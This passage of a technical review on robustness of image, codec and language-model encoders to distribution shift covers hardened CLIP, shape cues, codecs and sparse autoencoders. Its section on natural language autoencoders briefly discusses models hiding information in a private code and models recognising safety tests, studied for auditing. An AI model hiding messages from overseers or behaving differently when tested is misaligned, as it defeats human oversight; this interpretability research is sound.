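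### Encoders hardened against attack

Other developers have fine-tuned CLIP to resist adversarial images. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested whether these encoders also perform better under less artificial difficulties. They audited 22 vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, using three kinds of misleading picture.

The first kind contains misleading text, such as the word "dog" on a picture of a cat. Some are real photographs of objects with printed or handwritten labels attached. The second kind comes from ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that people identify correctly about 90% of the time. Its creators kept a photograph only if ResNet-50 networks misclassified it and gave the right answer a probability below 15%. For the third kind, Jia and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of animals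 in unusual scenes, such as green dogs stretching in fog. A search algorithm revised the prompts over eight generations to find those whose pictures a classifier most often misclassified.

Hardened CLIP encoders did worse than ordinary ones in most cases, although their accuracy on standard ImageNet photographs was comparable. They scored 34% on ImageNet-A and 32% on the photographs with attached labels, both lower than ordinary CLIP's scores. Ordinary CLIP was also unreliable, scoring only 38% on the generated animals, which belong to just ten classes.

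This is probably because hardening teaches an encoder to ignore very small changes to pixels, whereas a label stuck on a mug is a large, visible change. Similarly, Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were, on average, less accurate on ordinary video. Since the hardened encoders began as ordinary CLIP encoders, the fine-tuning seems the most likely cause. But the audit compares six hardened encoders with three ordinary ones, so other differences between the groups could contribute. SigLIP2, a newer family of encoders, did best overall, but this is even harder to explain because it differs from CLIP in both its training data and its loss function.

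Jia and colleagues also used heatmaps to see which image regions most influenced CLIP's answer. When a picture contained misleading text, the influence shifted from the object to the words. Hardening made the heatmaps smoother but did not remove this shift. The researchers then disabled CLIP's attention heads one at a time. (These are components inside a transformer, unrelated to the prediction heads discussed so far.) Certain heads responded disproportionately to text, which suggests that removing them might reduce this failure. The researchers found no such pattern for ImageNet-A or the generated animals, so those failures probably have more diffuse causes.

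The same encoders also did worse on misleading pictures when the researchers attached decoders that outline objects or answer questions about an image. Failure on such different tasks suggests that the encoder is the cause, but decoders trained on ordinary pictures may also mishandle unusual features.

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that earlier networks got wrong, and the search algorithm looked for prompts that cause errors. This selection lowers the scores, so none of them estimates accuracy on unfamiliar photographs in general.

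### Recognising objects by their outlines

Researchers can test which visual cues an encoder uses by removing one and seeing whether recognition fails. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study of this kind in *iScience*, comparing people with more than 200 networks of different designs and training methods. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. In a third version, many small objects filled the frame, which preserved their details but destroyed the usual outline.

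People did better than the networks whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone, and no network matched the human pattern of results across all the conditions. The networks were numerous and varied, so one unusual design is unlikely to explain the result. What the networks lack is less clear. A silhouette removes texture and internal detail, but it introduces a large black area that few training photographs contain, whereas people have seen shadows and silhouettes all their lives. A network could fail because it doesn't represent the overall shape, or because the black area produces misleading features.

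*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, compared networks with people on objects given the texture of something else, so that shape and texture suggested different answers. When the outer contour was the only shape cue, five leading networks answered correctly by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%. People were right in 87% of trials when asked about shape and 56% when asked about texture. The tests were not identical, because people knew which cue to judge, whereas a network had to divide its probability between the two answers. Even if either answer counts as correct, the networks were right in only about 61% of trials, well below the human score for shape. More than half of their correct answers came from shape, so texture was not their main cue.

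When the cues in an image conflict, a network may follow one even though it can also use the other. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead suppressed cues separately and found that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape. Such networks could still fail on silhouettes, because they might recognise the curve of an ear or the edge of a paw without representing how the parts fit together. The dependence on local shape was much weaker in newer architectures and with modern training methods. Networks also differed by field, with medical networks relying more on colour and satellite-image networks more on texture. A change in colour between two hospitals' images may therefore do more harm than the results on everyday photographs would suggest.

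*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests sensitivity to the arrangement of parts more directly. It uses pairs of images that show different objects but are made from the same patches, so only the arrangement distinguishes them. A control network limited to small areas of the image performed no better than chance, as expected. Other networks' performance varied widely, and those that did well also tended to be more robust to noise. That correlation doesn't show that learning about arrangement made them robust, because better training could have improved both.

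Researchers disagree about whether the remedy is better training or a different design. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that the bias towards texture comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that more data will not remove it. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report that networks trained on sequences of views and information about the camera's movement match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape. These experiments do not test silhouettes, but they weaken the case that neural networks in general cannot learn about whole shapes.

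Changing only the architecture can help a little on more ordinary shifts. Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMP*, trained several CLIP-style models on the same 12 million image-text pairs. The best model with Mamba encoders, which process an image as sequences of patches, averaged 35.2% on five shifted versions of ImageNet, compared with 33.2% for the best model with transformer encoders. The text encoder changed too, so the gain may not come entirely from how the model processes images.

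### Predicting the responses of neurons

Neuroscientists use image encoders to predict how neurons in the visual cortex will respond to a picture. They do this by linear probing, with a head that outputs a firing rate instead of a label. The decoder in a brain implant does the reverse, turning neural activity into movement or speech.

Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, tested how accurate such predictions are for unfamiliar images. Their dataset, MacaqueITBench, contains recordings from seven monkeys over 109 sessions. The monkeys saw 8,233 different images, each for 83 milliseconds at a time, while 640 electrodes recorded activity, mainly in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects.

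To create a shift, the researchers sorted each session's images by one property, such as colour saturation. They trained the head on the less saturated three quarters of the images and tested it on the most saturated quarter. In two other versions, they held out the least saturated quarter or a band near the middle. They did the same for hue, contrast, intensity and colour temperature, which gave 15 shifted tests per session. For comparison, they also held out a random quarter of the images. This left as many training images as in the tests on the highest and lowest quarters, so a shortage of data cannot explain the difference in results.

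The score was the squared correlation between predicted and actual responses, divided by the highest value that the noise in the recordings allows. Madan and colleagues then divided the score on the shifted images by the score on the random ones. With features from a ResNet-18, this ratio was 0.33 for images with high hue values, so the model kept about a third of its usual performance. Across eight networks and the five tests on high values, the ratio ranged from 0.66, for CLIP on images with high colour temperature, to 0.2, for a vision transformer on highly saturated images. Ratios were also below 1 for images in the lowest quarter of values and for features from earlier layers.

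Some of this loss may come from how the test images were chosen. The most saturated quarter of a set varies less in saturation than a random quarter does. If a neuron's response depends partly on saturation, the model has less variation to predict, which can lower the correlation even if the head extrapolates perfectly.

The experiment also tests the head more than the encoder. Madan and colleagues point out that the pictures were natural photographs, probably similar to those the networks were pre-trained on. Only the head had never been fitted to highly saturated images. It was fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so gives little weight to features that barely vary in the training images. If those features vary more among the held-out images and the neurons respond to them, the predictions will miss part of the response, even if the encoder's features are good.

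To predict the loss in performance, the researchers found each test image's nearest training image in the feature space of a ResNet-18 and averaged the cosine distances between them. Across the 15 shifted tests in all the sessions, this average had a rank correlation of −0.45 with performance. It predicted performance better than maximum mean discrepancy or a classifier trained to separate the two sets of images. In a separate test, they built training and test sets at different distances from each other. Performance fell from the familiar images to the near set and again to the far one, and the correlation between distance and performance was −0.49.

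A correlation of this size leaves most of the variation between tests unexplained, although Madan and colleagues call the distance a strong predictor. Liu and colleagues found correlations of about 0.9, but these are not directly comparable because they relate averages over thousands of photographs for just nine corruptions, and averaging removes much of the noise. For a single recording session, cosine distance can indicate that predictions are likely to be worse, but only roughly how much worse.

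## Experiments on encoder-decoder pairs: image codecs and readers of language-model activations

When an autoencoder reconstructs an unfamiliar picture badly, the encoder may have produced the wrong features, or the decoder may have produced the wrong picture from the right features. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) criticises earlier studies for judging encoders by their reconstructions, because pixel error also depends on the decoder's quality. To tell the two failures apart, researchers have to examine the encoder's features and know what those features should have been.

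### Holding out combinations of shape and position

Artificial pictures make this possible, because a program generates each one from a few known factors such as shape, position and colour. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) removed every picture with a square in the right half from one such dataset. The training pictures still included squares on the left, and hearts and ellipses on the right. The test pictures therefore combined familiar shapes and positions in ways that never occurred in training, which makes the shift out-of-support.

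The researchers also needed a network with a separate feature for each factor, so they gave a network two pictures and an instruction such as "take the shape from the second", and trained it to draw the combined picture. After training, one number in the feature vector mostly followed horizontal position and another followed shape. A square on the right should get the usual numbers for its shape and position. The encoder has failed if it doesn't produce those numbers, and the decoder has failed if the numbers are right but the drawing is wrong.

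The networks typically drew a shape in the right place but of the wrong kind, such as an ellipse instead of a square. The features were also wrong, having moved towards those of combinations in the training data. The same happened in a second dataset when the researchers held out blue and purple pill-shaped objects. In a third dataset, the features moved less but became more variable.

This doesn't prove that the encoder was the cause, because the encoder and decoder had been trained together. Montero and colleagues therefore trained encoders alone, with the true factor values as targets, and found the same drift towards familiar combinations. They also trained a complete autoencoder on all the pictures, froze its decoder and trained a new encoder without the held-out combinations. The model still made mistakes, which had to come from the new encoder because the frozen decoder could already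 draw squares on the right.

These experiments show that encoders fail, but they don't show that decoders would have succeeded. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025), decoders learned to draw a single bump at given coordinates, with one region of the picture left out of training. Given the correct coordinates of a point in that region, they drew several bumps. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) isolates decoder errors without hand-programmed features. For a picture with a new pair of objects, the researchers find two familiar pictures that each contain one of the objects in the same position. They take each object's features from its familiar picture and pass both to the decoder. The encoder never processes the unfamiliar picture, so the error comes entirely from the decoder.

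When Montero and colleagues held out certain pairs of floor and wall colours from training, the networks still got both the features and the drawings right. Floor and wall occupy different pixels, so a network can learn each colour separately, whereas shape and position together determine the same pixels, so a network has to learn how they interact. Two more elaborate kinds of autoencoder also failed on combinations involving shape. Montero and colleagues conclude that networks need to learn how the factors produce the picture, as well as how to tell them apart. Their networks were small and each was trained on only one artificial world, so an encoder pre-trained on millions of varied photographs might do better, if only because fewer combinations would be new to it.

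### How a learned image codec works

An image codec compresses a picture into a short string of bits and later decompresses it. In a learned codec, an encoder turns the picture x into features, and the codec rounds these to a limited set of values. A probability model estimates how likely each rounded value is, and a standard lossless procedure uses the estimates to write likely values with few bits and unlikely ones with many. The decoder recovers the rounded values and turns them into a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

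R + λ · D(x, x̂)

where R is the expected number of bits, D is the distortion, such as the mean squared error of the pixels, and λ sets how much the developers value quality relative to file size.

Encoding a value with estimated probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. Suppose 90% of the values in ordinary photographs are 0 and 10% are 1, and the model has learned these proportions. A 0 then takes 0.15 bits and a 1 takes 3.32, for an average of 0.47 bits per value. If an unusual picture produces equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the average rises to 1.74 bits, which is more than the 1 bit per value needed without compression.

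The decoder still recovers every value exactly, so this mistake makes the file larger without making the picture worse. A learned codec can also lose picture quality, with or without a larger file, if the encoder's features leave out something unusual or the decoder draws them incorrectly.

A learned image codec can also fail on an image like its training data if the sender and receiver use different devices. Both must compute identical probabilities, and *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (Lu, Shi and Ma, 2026) explains that tiny differences in arithmetic between devices can make the decoder lose synchronization with the encoder. Fixed-precision arithmetic in the probability model can prevent this.

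### What robustness costs a codec

Lei, Hassani and Saeedi Bidokhti (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning Compression*, were among the first to train codecs for unfamiliar inputs. Their codecs stored each handwritten digit in about 36 bits, so unusual digits could lower the quality but not lengthen the file. Rotating a digit or adding noise badly distorted the standard codec's output. To train more robust codecs, the researchers altered each training image in whatever way most increased its distortion, with a penalty for large alterations. The resulting codecs did better on heavily altered digits, but the more robust they were, the worse they did on ordinary ones.

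Lei and colleagues also proved that a very simple codec cannot avoid this trade-off. If it must store every number between 0 and 1 as one of two values, the best choice is 0.25 and 0.75, which gives a mean squared error of 0.021. If the inputs range from 0 to 1.2 instead, the same values give an error of 0.038. Changing them to 0.3 and 0.9 lowers that error to 0.030, the minimum for the wider range, but raises the error on the original range to 0.027. The proof assumes a fixed number of stored values, so it does not cover a codec that can use extra bits for unusual inputs.

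In the experiments, the method also affected how much distortion increased on ordinary images. For rotated digits, adding rotated copies to the training set worked about as well as training on the worst case, and distortion on upright digits stayed very low. Another codec estimated the angle of rotation, stored it in about 7 of the 36 bits and turned the digit upright before encoding it. Its distortion was much lower than the worst-case codec's at every angle. This worked because the researchers knew which change to expect, but the owner of a codec often doesn't know this.

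### Learned codecs against classic ones

Classic codecs such as JPEG are a useful control because they have no training data. If they lose as much quality on noisy pictures as learned codecs do, the pictures are probably just hard to compress. Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Neural Image Compression* by applying the ImageNet-C corruptions to two other sets of photographs. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which 10 more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error.

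On clean photographs, the codecs scored roughly 28 to 42 decibels, depending on how many bits they used. They reconstructed snowy pictures almost as well and blurred ones even better, presumably because blurring leaves less fine detail to store. Grainy shot noise lowered scores to the low 20s at the mildest severity and to 14 or less at the worst. Learned and classic codecs differed little here, so most of this loss came from the noise itself and not from a mismatch with training data.

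The codecs differed in which details they lost. Lieberman and colleagues split the error by spatial frequency, where low frequencies correspond to broad areas of light and shade and high frequencies to fine texture. When the codecs had the same overall score on clean photographs, a standard learned codec distorted the high frequencies most, JPEG2000 distorted mainly low and medium ones, and a newer learned codec spread its error fairly evenly. On heavily noisy pictures, both learned codecs lost mainly the highest frequencies. They reproduced the noise less faithfully than the classic codecs did, and their output was closer to the clean original.

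The researchers derived similar behaviour for a linear autoencoder, which keeps the directions in which its training images vary most and discards the others. Most of the variation in natural photographs is at low frequencies, so an autoencoder trained on them filters out fine detail, whether it is unwanted grain from a sensor or the texture of a rock that a geologist wants to examine.

The best codec also depended on how the picture was used afterwards. When a ResNet-50 classified lightly compressed pictures with high-frequency corruptions, the learned codecs raised its accuracy and the classic ones lowered it. Under heavier compression, JPEG raised accuracy and the learned codecs did not. All the learned codecs had the same training set, so training on more varied pictures might have changed these results.

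By October 2026, when Lu and colleagues published their survey, learned codecs compressed better on many public benchmarks than the still-picture versions of recent video standards, but reliability remained a problem. Training against perturbed inputs could still worsen compression of clean pictures, as Lei and colleagues had found. Probability models that predict each value from the ones before it save bits, but they can be more sensitive to unusual inputs, and one lost packet can corrupt the values that follow. Errors may also build up over repeated compression of the same picture. Progress on these problems is hard to judge because there is no common test, and studies use different perturbations and models of transmission errors.

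### Sparse autoencoders under shift

Other encoder-decoder pairs take their input from inside another network. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, or activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A sparse autoencoder turns such a vector x into a much longer vector z whose entries are mostly zero, then reconstructs x from it. In the basic version,

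z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)

The last term favours codes with few active entries. Researchers hope that each entry, or latent, will correspond to one recognisable concept. They use these codes mainly to interpret models, and sometimes to constrain fine-tuning. If the latents represent concepts, a classifier that uses them might also work better on text unlike its training data.

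Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text contains a certain phrase. They compared classifiers trained on the original activations with classifiers trained on a small set of latents, those whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. Most of the tests involved no shift in the text, but for eight tasks they trained on ordinary text and tested on altered text. They changed the language in three tasks, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in another three, and used harder versions of grammar and logic tests in the last two. On average, logistic regression on the original activations did better on the altered text than the classifiers built on latents.

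One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent did detect living rooms, so it was not spurious, but it was narrower than its label. Spurious latents seem to have been a smaller problem. Removing the latents that looked irrelevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another, far less than the shift had lowered it.

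In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (August 2025) reported the opposite for image encoders, that sparse features improve OOD generalization. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of three encoders, then fitted linear classifiers to either the original or the sparse features. The table shows accuracy in percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs and four shifted sets. The last column is the average over the shifted sets.

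| Features | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | ImageNet-A | Artistic renditions | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 | 67.6 |
| DINOv2, sparse | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 55.8 |
| CLIP, sparse | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 | 55.4 |
| ResNet | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 | 32.4 |
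| ResNet, sparse | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 |

These figures do not support the general claim. Sparse features raised accuracy in five of the twelve shifted tests and lowered it in seven, and average accuracy on the shifted tests fell for all three encoders. CLIP gained about as much on ImageNetV2 as on ordinary photographs, so its gain probably reflects the usual tendency of the two accuracies to rise together, not effective robustness. The strongest evidence of a real benefit is DINOv2's gain of 3.6 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 0.6 on ordinary photographs, but the same features lowered its accuracy on artistic renditions by almost nine points.

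The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, though differences in method may explain some of the gains on images. Olson and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on ImageNet, the same photographs used to train the classifiers, and suspect that this made the classes easier to fit. This overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy returned to roughly the original level when they removed the sparsity penalty. They also used the same training settings for every classifier and acknowledge that tuning might have improved the classifiers trained on the original features. Kantamneni and colleagues did tune their baselines, so their sparse autoencoders faced stronger competition.

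Neither study shows which half of a sparse autoencoder is responsible for its failures. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues investigated this with synthetic activations in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (March 2026). They gave each concept its own direction and made each activation by adding up the directions of a few active concepts. There were more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlapped. A good decoder should contain these directions as the columns of W₂, which the researchers call a dictionary.

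The test activations combined concepts that were never active together in training. For example, if concept 1 always appears with concept 2 in training, concept 2 is a spurious feature for a classifier meant to detect concept 1.

To test the encoder and decoder separately, the researchers replaced the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each input from scratch. FISTA is not trained, so new combinations of concepts should not affect it. With the true dictionary, a classifier on FISTA's codes was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With a dictionary taken from the decoder of a trained sparse autoencoder, replacing the encoder hardly helped, because many of the dictionary's columns pointed in the wrong directions. The decoder was therefore the main obstacle, although the encoder also had faults.

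Montero and colleagues found that an encoder could fail even with a good decoder. This is compatible with the sparse autoencoder results because a sparse autoencoder's decoder is only a list of directions, and an algorithm can work out the right code from a correct list. No such shortcut exists for a decoder that generates images.

Learning a correct dictionary is difficult. A method that learns it with FISTA and no trained encoder reached 92% on new combinations with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear classifier on the activations themselves. With many more concepts, it did worse than the linear classifier.

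The same paper also tests the method on real language models, but without a shift, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text. On eight tasks with the model Gemma-2-2B, the method averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for a classifier on the original activations and 94.6% for one on a sparse autoencoder's codes. The method is evidently practical on real activations, but it is still unknown whether it would handle new combinations of concepts in them.

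### Putting activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that uses ordinary text as the code between encoder and decoder. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers still have to work out what each latent means. The encoder, or verbalizer, is a copy of the language model under study. It receives one activation vector in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs. The decoder, or reconstructor, is a copy of the model's earlier layers with a linear output layer. It receives the paragraphs and outputs a vector that should match the original.

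An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation as a token, so the first stage of training uses summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes for many snippets of text. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from the summary.

The two halves then train together on reconstruction. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor turns it back into a vector. The error is the squared distance between this vector and the original activation. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent. Gradients cannot pass back through the choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a low error more likely. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing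 the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of joint training.

The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether a description is true. The encoder and decoder could even develop a private code, hiding information in the choice of words or the order of points. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French before passing them to the decoder. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

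The descriptions are often partly wrong. When another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked their claims about the text that the language model had been processing, a substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly the same throughout training even as reconstruction improved. One description of a text on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general topic were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

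Reconstruction error is only a weak check on such claims. Deleting a true claim usually raised the error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. False claims related to the topic also affected the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims. This makes sense, because a description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty still gives the reconstructor the right subject.

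The researchers measured these error rates on text similar to the training text, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar activations. Anthropic mainly uses the method on conversations and coding sessions, which differ from the general text used in training, to help auditors look for signs of bad behaviour. The evidence there consists mostly of individual cases and indirect tests. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

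The researchers also tested whether the descriptions identify activations that influence what a model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions to vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed in about half the attempts.

Another experiment looked for descriptions suggesting that the model recognised it was in a safety test. These were more common in evaluations than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. Only 2 of 50 internal coding sessions produced such descriptions, and both were about designing evaluations. Researchers cannot calculate an error rate from these results because nobody can directly observe whether a model takes a situation to be a test. For claims about the text of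 a conversation, they could calculate one by checking each claim against the transcript, as they did for general text.

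## Trials of transfer learning

Theory predicts that pre-training should help with inputs that a classifier's own training data could not have produced, such as night photographs, but not with spurious features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pre-trained image classifiers with 78 trained from scratch, and the results were a first sign that the benefit depends on the shift. All the classifiers finished their training on ImageNet. On ImageNet Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings of the same classes, some pre-trained classifiers had substantial effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, the test set collected by ImageNet's original procedure, none of them had more than 1.80 points. The largest network had a billion parameters and had learned from two billion image-text pairs, so more scale alone seems unlikely to help on ImageNetV2.

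### Four constructed shifts and three natural ones

These classifiers differed in many ways at once, so the researchers also built four shifts by altering ImageNet itself:

| Shift | Training photographs | Test photographs | Effective robustness from pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint (in-support) | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | Close to zero |
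| Class proportions (in-support) | 500 classes are four times rarer than the other 500 | Proportions reversed | Close to zero |
| New tint (out-of-support) | No tint | All have a random tint | Substantial |
| Flip (out-of-support) | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

For each shift, they fine-tuned two pre-trained vision transformers and compared them with one of the same size trained from scratch. The clearest comparison is between the two tint experiments, because both used test photographs with random tints. Pre-training helped when tints were new to the classifier, but not when it had learned to rely on them during training. Making the spurious tint a stronger or weaker cue did not change this.

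Natural shifts mix in-support and out-of-support pictures, so the researchers split each of three shifted test sets into the two kinds. They trained a classifier to tell each set from ImageNet, and counted a picture as out-of-support if they estimated from the classifier's output that it was less than a fifth as likely to come from ImageNet as from the shifted set. Pre-trained networks had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support drawings in ImageNet Sketch than on the in-support ones, and likewise in ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and cartoons. On ImageNetV2 they had very little on either part. The researchers suggest that ImageNetV2 is difficult because it contains harder pictures, not new kinds of picture. That is plausible, but it means that pre-training does not always help on pictures that this test counts as out-of-support.

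The researchers also tested whether pre-training helps more when combined with a method against bias, which retrains only the last layer on data balanced across groups. They trained models on satellite images from 2002 to 2012, tested them on images from 2016 and 2017, and scored each model by its accuracy in the region where it did worst. Pre-training and retraining each gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave the most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images.

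One trial tested models on classifying hair colour in CelebA, a set of face photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. Fine-tuning a pre-trained CLIP model on the whole dataset gave very little effective robustness for the group it classified worst. The researchers then took 32 photographs of women and edited a copy of each to give the woman the opposite hair colour. Fine-tuning on these 64 pictures produced a model that was accurate overall and much more robust than the one fine-tuned on the full dataset, even though the 64 pictures included no men. Networks trained from scratch on edited pictures also became robust, but they needed many more pictures to reach similar accuracy. The method requires someone to know which feature is spurious and to be able to change the right answer without changing anything else, which is harder when replacing a dog with a cat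 than when recolouring hair.

### What the pre-training data contribute

Some early evidence came from *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which used seven datasets to train models on one kind of text and test them on another. When judging how similar two sentences were in meaning, an older recurrent network scored over 35% lower on the new kind of text than on the familiar kind, while RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer, scored slightly higher. Pre-trained transformers were also better at detecting text unlike their training data. Many older models trained on film reviews were more confident about unrelated text than about new reviews.

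Making a pre-trained model larger did not reduce its loss on new text. RoBERTa was more robust than the large version of BERT, and a main difference between them is that RoBERTa was trained on more text. But the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens, while GloVe, the word vectors used in some of the less robust models, was trained on about 840 billion.

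CLIP can classify photographs without fine-tuning (zero-shot). Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that its accuracy drops by 6 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most networks trained on ImageNet. They consider five possible causes of the smaller drop: the number of training images, the choice of those images, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for giving matching images and captions similar vectors.

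To test the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with this text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both kinds of network fell on roughly the same line relating ID to OOD accuracy, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP.

The researchers then removed most of the language from a dataset that does produce robust models, about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. They trained a network to learn features from the photographs alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose text named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained with all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

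Prompts, contrastive training and the number of training images did not explain CLIP's effective robustness either. Across more than a hundred variations in the prompts, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and it rose by as much as mixing in random guesses would raise it. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone produced little or no effective robustness. Earlier experiments had shown that training on fewer images of the same kind lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. The remaining explanation is the choice of images, and Fang and colleagues credit the diversity of CLIP's training set. Their experiments show that the choice of images matters, but they don't show whether variety in general helps or whether the web simply contains pictures like those in the tests.

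### Has CLIP already seen the "new" pictures?

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that LAION-400M, a public dataset of captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP, contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet Sketch. ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04% of them. A CLIP model correctly classified up to 69% of the drawings with duplicates in its training data, but 35% of those with no close match.

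To find out how much this similarity mattered, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set for each test drawing and deleted every LAION image that was more similar still. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left LAION as unlike the test as ImageNet is. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on the drawings, compared with 50.2% before the deletion. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would score about 14%. Near-copies of the test therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

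The earlier study's deletion removed drawings that resembled a test drawing, such as one of a similar dog, but left many drawings of other things. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to remove all renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Using a threshold chosen for 98% precision, they found that renditions made up at least 7.9% of a deduplicated LAION, or about 16 million images, and still at least 6.4% of the set that the earlier study had cleaned.

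They then trained CLIP only on the 57 million images that the classifier confidently marked as natural. This model did much worse on renditions, and the researchers conclude that web-scale training gives only an illusion of generalization to new styles. This conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the strict threshold also discarded the roughly 64% of images that were ambiguous, so the natural set lost other kinds of variety along with the drawings. Even so, the experiment tests generalization to a new style more directly than deleting near-copies does.

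The two studies disagree more about what should count as new than about the facts. A CLIP model that has seen many drawings, but none that closely match the test drawings, still recognises many of them, which is a useful kind of generalization. A model that has never seen drawings does much worse. Drawings are out-of-support for ImageNet but in-support for LAION. Calling CLIP's success on drawings "OOD generalization" means comparing the test data with the fine-tuning data and ignoring the pre-training data.

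The same objection applies to the natural shifts that Cohen-Wang and colleagues split, because networks pre-trained on web images had probably been trained on many drawings. It applies less to their flipped photographs, since upside-down pictures are presumably rare on the web. An encoder already trained on night scenes is useful to a developer, whether or not we call that generalization. But high accuracy on drawings is little evidence that the same encoder will work on images that are rare on the web, such as those from a new medical scanner.

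The test sets need cleaning too. In several standard ones, including ImageNet-R, at least 5% of the pictures are in the opposite style to the one the set is meant to represent. Scores on a set of renditions that includes ordinary photographs will overstate how well a model handles renditions.

### What fine-tuning can undo

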